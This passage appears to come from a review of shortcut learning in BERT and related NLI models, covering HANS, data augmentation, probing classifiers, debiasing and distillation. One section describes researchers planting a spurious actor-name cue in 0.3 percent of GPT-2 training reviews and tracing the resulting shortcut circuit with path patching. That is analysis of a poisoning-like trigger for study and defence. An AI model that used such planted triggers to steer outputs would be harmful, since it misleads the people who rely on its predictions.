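The adverbs are the best evidence that BERT learned something general. It had seen neither adverb template in the added data, yet it correctly treated "probably" and "certainly" differently. BERT's perfect score on "unless" is much weaker evidence, because it also rejected almost every "because" sentence. It had apparently switched from accepting all such clauses to rejecting them all. It seems to have learned a new shortcut for passives too. The added data still contained passives whose correct label was non-entailment, and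 McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to give every passive that label.

The full set of 30,000 examples also improved BERT's accuracy on comparison sentences written by another research group. Accuracy on the short non-entailment pairs rose from 28 to 73 percent, while accuracy on the entailment pairs stayed at 100 percent, so BERT had not simply become more likely to predict non-entailment. On the long pairs, accuracy rose only from 26 to 33 percent. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

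### A few hundred swapped sentences

Adding 30,000 examples might teach BERT some syntax it did not have before. Min, McCoy and colleagues used far fewer in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) to distinguish between two hypotheses. The "missed connection" hypothesis is that BERT already extracts the relevant syntax, but MNLI has too few examples that connect it to inference. If so, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others. The "representational inadequacy" hypothesis is that pre-trained BERT lacks the syntax. If so, it would need many examples of each construction and would generalise little between them.

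In their most successful method, the researchers took a sentence from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as the premise. They swapped its subject and object to make the hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair neutral. Some of these labels were wrong, since a buyer who met a seller was also met by the seller. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each of three quantities of added pairs and compared the results with 100 runs on plain MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI was 84 percent in every condition. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent:

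| HANS pairs | Correct label | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Lexical overlap | Entailment | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
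| All of HANS | Both | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1 percent of the training set, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right. It also improved on constructions that were not in the added data. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy rose from 41 to 89 percent on sentences with prepositional phrases and from 33 to 83 percent on sentences with relative clauses. For example, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists". Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the examples had to be grammatically informative. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had much of the syntax and needed only a few examples to use it.

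But the overall score rose by only five points, because BERT became worse at recognising entailment. For lexical overlap, BERT gained 45 points on the non-entailment pairs and lost 19 on the entailment pairs, so it did become better at telling them apart. For subsequences, it gained 18 points and lost 14, so most of that change came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

BERT may also have learned a cruder rule from the swapped sentences, that a hypothesis does not follow if its words come in a different order from the premise's. This would explain why accuracy hardly improved on subsequences, which keep the order. It would also explain why accuracy was only 13 percent on passives whose main words keep their order, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". Min and colleagues instead suspect that BERT's pre-trained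 representations of passives are weak. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT was still right 67 percent of the time when the order changed but the hypothesis did follow, as with "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors".

These repairs therefore show that BERT can learn to use word order from a few hundred examples. It still fails on most constructions unlike those in the added data, so the repairs are not evidence that it has learned the correct rule.

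### One hundred runs of the same model

Even without extra data, BERT does not always learn the same thing from MNLI. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pre-trained weights and lasted three epochs, or passes over the data. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classification layer and the order of the training examples.

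On MNLI's matched development set, the models were almost interchangeable. Two of them gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. On HANS pairs where the correct answer is non-entailment, they differed enormously (accuracy in percent):

| Test pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
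| Lexical overlap, all constructions | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – subject-object swap | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence, all constructions | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent, all constructions | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Accuracy varied most on pairs with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". One model was right on 4 percent of these pairs and another on 76 percent. The researchers argue that this happens because training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, so small accidents decide which one a model reaches. We would expect this if MNLI does not distinguish the shortcut from the correct rule. The range might have been even wider if they had also repeated the pre-training.

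The single BERT model in the original HANS paper scored below these averages on both non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and subject-object swaps, so the paper made BERT look somewhat worse than a typical run. The variation also complicates distillation studies, because a student could score 20 points lower than its teacher on these pairs due to the seed alone, and only repeated runs can rule that out.

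But the variation between seeds gives only limited support to the case against the data and the fine-tuning, because the seed affected how strongly BERT relied on the shortcut, but every model still relied on it. The best of the 100 models scored 55 percent on lexical overlap, barely above guessing, and none exceeded 24 percent on either of the other heuristics.

### What rare examples contribute

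MNLI contains some minority examples, and pre-trained models seem to learn from them. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, count 727 non-entailment pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, which is less than 0.2 percent of the training set. The HANS paper reports only 261, probably because the two groups matched words differently.

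The researchers fine-tuned several models for 20 epochs instead of the usual three or four, with five seeds each, and kept the version that did best on ordinary development data. These are their average accuracies in percent:

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
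| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. Both models were fine-tuned on the same NLI examples, so RoBERTa-base's lead of nearly 12 points on HANS suggests that pre-training matters a great deal.

To test whether pre-training alone teaches models to handle sentences like those in HANS, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and after they had removed 6.4 percent of the data, most of the pre-trained models did no better than guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs had little effect. Pre-training apparently helps a model generalise from minority examples but cannot replace them.

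Removing 6.4 percent takes out about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Many of the removed pairs must have had only partial overlap, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the 727. A smaller experiment on paraphrases is more precise. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on the Quora questions together with other datasets, and it scored 45.9 percent on PAWS, the paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share the same words. They then removed 228 of the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs, all with the same words but different meanings, and accuracy fell to 38.2 percent. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3 percent.

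Minority examples also explain why some heuristics persist more than others. About 85 percent of the 727 MNLI pairs contradict only the broad lexical overlap heuristic, and after the long fine-tuning, BERT-base had improved most on HANS's lexical overlap pairs. It scored 75.8 percent on those, counting both labels, but only 59.1 percent on constituent pairs and 52.7 percent on subsequence pairs.

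### Longer training and larger models

Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model fits the common patterns first and takes much longer to fit the exceptions. Its training error on minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. A developer who stops training when the MNLI development score levels off will therefore stop too early for HANS.

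Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models after one epoch and after six on the lexical overlap part of HANS. They measure reliance on the heuristic as accuracy on the entailment pairs minus accuracy on the non-entailment pairs. A model that always answers "entailment" has a gap of 100 points. Each figure is the median of six runs:

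| Model | Epochs | Entailment correct (%) | Non-entailment correct (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

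(The last gap is as the paper prints it; the two accuracies differ by 7.2 points.) Bandel and colleagues conclude that longer training leads models to abandon the heuristic. This is convincing for RoBERTa, which learned to reject false hypotheses while still accepting nearly all the true ones, but not for BERT-base, whose gap shrank by 75 points largely because it started rejecting true hypotheses. The average of BERT-base's two accuracies rose only from about 50 to 53 percent, so it had stopped favouring entailment without getting much better at recognising it. Tu and colleagues report 75.8 percent for the same pairs, which suggests that BERT-base can do better with more epochs or different training settings.

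Bandel and colleagues also looked to pre-training to explain the larger models' advantage. On sentences to which language models assign high probability, large and base versions predicted words almost equally well. On low-probability sentences, the large versions did 15 to 33 percent better. The researchers speculate that larger models are better at learning rare patterns in general, and that this carries over to rare examples in fine-tuning. The comparison fits that idea but does not test it directly, which would require changing how well a model handles rare patterns and measuring the effect on HANS.

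Larger models and longer training did not solve the paraphrase problem. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 94.8 percent of the PAWS pairs that were paraphrases but only 23.9 percent of those that were not. Tu and colleagues point out that PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words rather than 9.2. When they trained models on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90 percent on PAWS. So the number of minority examples a model needs depends on how difficult the pattern is.

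### Newer models and newer data

Recent work confirms the earlier findings for BERT. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduced an automatic search for shortcuts and applied it to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both fine-tuned on MNLI. A language model proposes surface patterns, statistical tests keep those that predict a label, and another step removes each pattern from a sentence pair without changing the pair's meaning. If the model's predicted probability for the associated label falls, the model was using the pattern. Of ten patterns in MNLI, this test confirmed nine for BERT-base, including word overlap and negation, but only six for RoBERTa-base, which did not rely on the cues for contradiction that BERT used. A cue can therefore be present in the data without every model using it.

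Larger language models can still learn the overlap shortcut if the fine-tuning data encourage it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has more than sixty times as many parameters as BERT-base. They trained it on MNLI and then on artificial examples in which every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. Ordinary synthetic examples, written by another copy of Llama-2 trained on MNLI, did not consistently lower this accuracy. Complete overlap was more than twice as common among the synthetic entailment pairs as among MNLI's, but about 90 percent of the overlapping pairs were entailments in both datasets. The association between overlap and the label was therefore nearly the same in both, which fits the view that this association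 drives the shortcut.

New datasets can contain the same artifact, though careful selection can weaken it. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a baseline that looks only at word overlap. It labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and those with the least as neutral. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57 percent on the unfiltered data and 40 percent on a filtered hard subset.

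Replacing the sentences with a more abstract representation may not remove the shortcut either. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on graphs of who did what to whom instead of on sentences. On HANS, these models were even more biased toward entailment than models trained on text. The paper suggests, as a possible explanation, that they learned to match the labels in the two graphs while ignoring how the graphs connect them. This would be the word-overlap heuristic applied to graph labels.

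Evidence on large language models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI, is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested such models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on inferences involving metaphors. The models tended to do worse when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words. This could mean that the models rely on overlap, but pairs with less overlap also tended to be longer and may simply be harder. Distinguishing these explanations would require pairs with high overlap in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, as in HANS.

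With enough fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large therefore largely stops relying on the shortcut for the lexical overlap pairs in HANS. BERT-base still relies on it, as do larger models when given paraphrases. These results do not establish whether today's best models share BERT's weakness, because Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 are not among the strongest models of 2026 and the metaphor results do not test the heuristic directly.

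### The reply: a shortcut learned by default

Researchers who emphasise BERT's failures can accept nearly all of these results. If a model avoids a shortcut only with the right seed, a larger architecture, three times the usual training or specially written examples, it still learns the shortcut by default. People who use BERT-base normally fine-tune it for about three epochs on the data they have and choose a version by its score on similar data. All 100 models trained in roughly this way scored far below chance on subsequences and constituents.

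The repairs also depend on knowing which shortcut to fix. Min and colleagues could write useful examples because HANS had already shown that word order was the problem. A developer working on a new task may not know which cues its annotators left in the data. Longer training doesn't require this knowledge, but it helps only if the training set contains enough counterexamples.

The reply is right about how BERT-base behaves in ordinary use, but the model is capable of better, since the same pre-trained model learned to reject subject-object swaps after seeing 405 examples. The data also don't fully explain the results, because RoBERTa-base learned much more than BERT-base from the same 392,702 pairs. The shortage of counterexamples encourages the shortcut, and a model's size, pre-training and fine-tuning determine how much it can learn from the few that exist.

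## What probing shows about the features BERT holds and the features it uses

Min and colleagues' results with swapped sentences suggest that BERT already has the syntactic information it needs for HANS but fails to use it. However, the extra training data could also have taught BERT that information. Researchers can look for it more directly by training a probing classifier on BERT's internal vectors.

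### How a probing classifier works

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that takes another model's internal vectors as its input. To test whether BERT represents who did what to whom, a researcher runs labelled sentences through BERT and records the vectors for the relevant nouns. The researcher then trains the probe to predict from these vectors whether a noun names the one acting or the one acted upon, and measures its accuracy on new sentences. BERT's weights stay fixed, so only the probe learns. A second probe, trained on vectors from a BERT with random weights, gives a baseline for accuracy without pre-training.

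Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, trained eight kinds of probe on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on MNLI. Four of the results, as F1 scores in percent, were:

| Property | Pre-trained BERT | BERT after MNLI | Word vectors without context | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | 97.4 | 88.5 | 83.9 |
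| Constituents | 84.4 | 82.2 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 95.5 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | 92.5 | 79.3 | 77.8 |

Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so only the drop on constituents clearly exceeds noise. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI gets most of HANS's subject-object swaps wrong, yet a probe can recover semantic roles from its vectors almost as well as before fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues also searched for a linear transformation under which the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of steps between the words in a parse tree. The match was only slightly worse after fine-tuning, and most of the decline was in the last layer. They conclude that the linguistic information survives fine-tuning but may not always contribute to the prediction.

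This argument has a gap because these probes use the vectors of individual words, while BERT's classification layer uses only the vector for the front marker. Information about roles could be in the word vectors without reaching the vector that determines the label.

### Control tasks and description length

A high probe score can also mislead because the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn to label the vector for "walk" as a verb just by recognising the word, even if the vector contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

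Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as

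selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have reached its score largely by memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

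Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one appears to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that the word is easier to identify from that layer.

A weakness of control tasks is that they assume the vectors don't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags. Taken at face value, that score would make the probe the least selective of those compared, which would contradict the paper's other tests. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the internal mechanisms of AI models, presents selectivity as a way to tell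 whether a probe's success reflects the representation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes this measure as a problem of sending messages. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

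In the "online" version, Alice sends a first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both sides train a probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total number of bits is the description length. If a property is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the total is small. Researchers often report the result as compression:

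compression = bits needed without a probe / bits needed with the probe.

For 10,000 balanced yes/no labels, the first number is 10,000 bits, so a compression of 3.2 means the labels took 3,125 bits. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative that trains a single probe and adds a penalty for its complexity.

Both corrections help establish that the information is in the vectors, but they can't show that BERT uses it, because neither involves changing anything inside BERT or looking at its predictions.

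### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Merchant and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changes each layer of BERT. Using 5,000 tokens, they calculated how similar every pair of tokens was in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had not changed how the tokens relate to each other. After training on MNLI, the lower layers had hardly changed, and even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 on sentences from Wikipedia. The changes were larger on sentences from MNLI.

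Layers near the output may change most because they receive the strongest training signal, so the researchers also tested which changes were necessary. They froze BERT from the bottom up during fine-tuning, and MNLI accuracy fell little until the freeze reached the last two of the twelve layers. When they removed the upper layers, a BERT with a few layers left came close to full accuracy (the paper mentions three layers in one place and six in another). By contrast, training BERT to parse sentences changed it from the fourth or fifth layer up.

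Merchant and colleagues infer that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing. We would expect this if surface cues are enough for many examples, although the experiment does not show which cues the shortened models used. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) reports a compatible result on five other tasks or datasets, with two different probing techniques. Fine-tuning pushed examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original arrangement of the vectors. So fine-tuning seems mostly to select among features that BERT already has, but these results do not explain why it would select the worse one.

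### Why fine-tuning selects the easier feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that the choice depends on two things. One is how easily the pre-trained model can extract the correct feature compared with the shortcut. The other is how many training examples contradict the shortcut. They measure the first as

relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(correct feature),

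where MDL is the description length. A value below 1 means that the shortcut is easier to extract.

They first tested this on a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2, and the correct rule varied. When the rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network ignored the shortcut once 0.1 percent of its 200,000 training examples contradicted it. When the rule was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the description length was more than a thousand times greater. In that case, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples contradicted the shortcut.

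The researchers then fine-tuned BERT and other language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of a correct feature and a shortcut. In one pair, the correct feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. The ungrammatical "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the shortcut, so it is a minority example.

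For each combination, Lovering and colleagues raised the share of minority examples in steps from zero to 50 percent and recorded the lowest share at which the model classified almost everything correctly. The easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer minority examples the model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained language model. When the correct feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models could learn the right rule with no minority examples.

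This could explain BERT's results on HANS. BERT can represent word order, but if word overlap is much easier to extract, MNLI's few counterexamples are not enough to make the model prefer word order. Lovering and colleagues were motivated by HANS but did not measure how easily BERT can extract these features on MNLI, so the explanation remains an extrapolation from simpler tasks.

Their measure also makes some correlation between extractability and use likely. Unlike an ordinary probe, it lets all of the model's weights change. In the language experiments, they measured the correct feature's extractability by training a model to separate minority examples from examples with both features. The fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction to avoid the shortcut. The result is still useful for prediction, but it is closer to showing that models use the features they learn quickly than to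 linking frozen vectors with behaviour. The researchers say that they have not shown a causal relationship, and they suggest testing for one by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and seeing whether the model then uses it more.

Image models show a similar pattern. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained on two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. Some networks relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the label was simpler. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that the idea is harder to apply to models that learn from examples in a prompt.

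### How much pre-training a preference for syntax requires

The longer pre-training that gave RoBERTa-base its lead over BERT-base on HANS could have improved its syntactic features or strengthened its tendency to use them. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities by pre-training twelve RoBERTa models on one million to one billion words and comparing them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion.

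They fine-tuned each model on 20 artificial tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. For example, every positive sentence might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. Because a model cannot rely on a feature it cannot represent, they also trained the models on each feature separately and excluded runs in which a model could not learn the feature.

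Most models learned most of the features when trained on them separately, although two syntactic features required about 100 million words of pre-training. The preference for linguistic features came much later. The twelve smaller-data models mostly chose the surface feature, and only RoBERTa-base chose the linguistic one with any regularity. Even RoBERTa-base often chose the surface feature. The researchers then replaced up to 1 percent of the training data with examples that contradicted the surface rule:

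| Words in pre-training | Share of contradicting examples at which the linguistic rule began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1 percent, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3 and 1 percent |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1 and 0.3 percent |
| About 30 billion | Already in transition at zero |

The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without contradicting examples, but they strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters.

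BERT's 3.3 billion words of pre-training fall between the last two rows, where the preference begins to emerge, but Warstadt and colleagues did not test BERT. They also considered smaller networks for the smaller corpora, so the rows may differ in network size as well as amount of text. And they expect inference to require more pre-training than these tasks, because it combines syntax with word meaning and knowledge of the world. Their results still suggest that a model can represent a linguistic feature long before it tends to rely on it. The HANS and probing results seem to show that BERT, too, represents features it does not tend to rely on.

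### Debiased models that encode more of the bias

A model that can hold syntax without using it can presumably also hold a shortcut without using it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports evidence of this in models trained to avoid shortcuts.

The debiasing methods tested start with a weak model that learns the shortcut. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives the correct label. With γ at 2, an example's weight is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.81 when p is 0.1. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. Another method, product of experts, combines the two models' predictions during training.

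Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes on BERT's [CLS] vector. One probe predicted whether all the hypothesis's words occurred in the premise, and another predicted whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise. Both had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The table shows the probes' compression alongside the models' accuracy on the matching non-entailment pairs in HANS, averaged over five runs on MNLI. The two methods marked "Tiny" use Turc and colleagues' two-layer BERT-Tiny as the weak model.

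| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts (Tiny) | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss (Tiny, trained jointly) | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

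Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method made it even easier while improving accuracy on HANS. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression. The increase was specific to the shortcuts, since debiased and ordinary fine-tuned models differed little on average across nine probes for other properties, such as tense and sentence length.

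Debiasing often makes bias easier to extract, but not always. On SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS without raising compression above its level under ordinary fine-tuning. On FEVER, compression rose only slightly, from 2.97 to at most 3.31. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the comparison and found that every existing method it tested made several biases easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, did not.

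A model can encode a shortcut more clearly yet rely on it less, because a probe and the model's classification layer weight the same vector differently. Suppose one number in the vector represents word overlap and another represents whether the two sentences assign the same roles. A biased classification layer gives the first number a large weight and the second a small one. Debiasing could reduce the first weight to zero while making the overlap number larger and less noisy. The prediction would no longer depend on overlap, but a new probe, trained with its own weights, could detect overlap more easily than before.

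Debiasing might require a model to detect overlap. A model can treat overlapping pairs more carefully than others only if it can recognise them, and these methods give extra weight to the pairs where that care helps. Mendelson and Belinkov do not test this explanation, but they say that the extra information is not necessarily harmful and may help a model generalise. In any case, high compression does not measure reliance on a shortcut, and the same caution applies when comparing a teacher's vectors with a student's.

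### Tracing a shortcut through a network

To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in their search for shortcuts by editing BERT's input sentences, which shows that a cue matters but not which parts of the network respond to it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) intervened inside a network instead. They studied GPT-2, a language model that reads text from left to right, and planted a shortcut in a set of film reviews.

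A "good" actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews, and a "bad" actor's name only in negative ones. The planted names occurred in 0.3 percent of the 24,862 training reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews still fell from 84 to 54 percent when the researchers replaced the original actor with the "bad" one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 percent when they substituted the "good" one.

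The researchers located the cause with a technique called path patching, which takes three passes through the model:

1. They run a review containing the planted name and record the difference between the scores for the two labels.
2. They run the same review with a neutral name and store the output of every component.
3. They run the original review again, but replace one component's output with the stored version.

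If the score difference changes substantially in the third pass, that component carried the effect of the name. Repeating the procedure shows which earlier components supplied it with information.

Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the last layers. Early components, chiefly the first feed-forward layer, retrieved information associated with the name, and the heads carried it to the position where GPT-2 predicts the label. To test this account, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted only this circuit's activations for the "bad" actor into reviews with a neutral name. This reproduced 57 percent of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative ones, so other parts of the network must carry some of the effect.

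With the heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. A probe could have found the actor's identity in many parts of GPT-2, but it could not have shown that these heads turn the name into a label or that the model classifies ordinary reviews almost as well without them.

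Probes can also complement interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which patched states will succeed. Because states from earlier positions succeed more often, a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by shuffling labels within each position. Its probes still outperform the controls.

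Eshuijs and colleagues caution that other shortcuts may work differently. An actor's name is a cue in one place, but word overlap is a relationship between two sentences, which BERT reads in both directions at once. We therefore cannot infer from their circuit how BERT processes overlap on MNLI. The evidence that BERT encodes the relevant syntax but fails to use it still comes mainly from combining the probes with the retraining experiments.

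## The view that students take shortcuts from the teacher's outputs

BERT can represent who did what to whom and still base its answers on word overlap. In task-specific distillation, a student learns from BERT's answers, so it may learn to rely on word overlap too. On this view, the teacher's soft labels contain its errors and misplaced confidence, and the student learns both because matching the labels lowers its loss. Some researchers go further and argue that distillation exaggerates the teacher's tendencies.

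### A biased teacher and ten exceptions

Suppose a training set has 100 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 90 pairs but not in the other ten, which are the minority examples. This nine-to-one ratio is close to MNLI's, which is about eight to one. For simplicity, the example has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

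A teacher that looks only at overlap cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. The best it can do is give all 100 pairs a probability of 0.9 for entailment, because that label is right 90 percent of the time. At temperature 1, the student's loss is again smallest at the weighted average of the annotators' label and the teacher's soft label. On a minority example, the annotators' label gives entailment a probability of zero, so the average is λ · p, where p is the teacher's probability of entailment. With λ at 0.9, different teachers would lead to these probabilities of entailment:

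| Teacher | Teacher, on the 90 | Teacher, on the ten | Student, on the 90 | Student, on the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (annotators' labels alone) | – | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Looks only at overlap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Has partly learned the exceptions | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Has memorised the exceptions | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

With either of the middle two teachers, the student gets all ten minority examples wrong, even though its loss includes the annotators' correct labels. The student predicts entailment on a minority example whenever λ · p is above 0.5. With λ at 0.9, the labels can therefore correct the teacher's mistakes only when p is between 0.5 and about 0.56. With λ at 0.5, a student trained on the overlap-only teacher would be at 0.45, just low enough to get these examples right.

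The soft labels also remove most of the reduction in loss that the student would get from learning the correct rule. Suppose the student starts by giving every pair 0.9. With the annotators' labels alone, its total loss over the 100 pairs is 32.5 (using natural logarithms), and learning to recognise the ten exceptions would reduce this to zero. With the overlap-only teacher, recognising them would reduce the loss by only about 0.4. If word order is hard for the student to learn, the soft labels therefore provide little training signal for learning it.

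All this depends on the teacher mislabelling some of its own training examples. Image classifiers often make few such errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 (a standard image network) that correctly labelled 99.97 percent of its training images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. But their RoBERTa-base teacher, after about four passes over MNLI, got only 92.9 percent of the training pairs right. It made nearly 28,000 errors, far more than the few hundred pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. They do not report which pairs the teacher got wrong, but Tu and colleagues found that minority examples take many epochs to fit. An ordinary NLI teacher therefore probably still gets many of them wrong when distillation begins.

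### What the probabilities reveal when the labels agree

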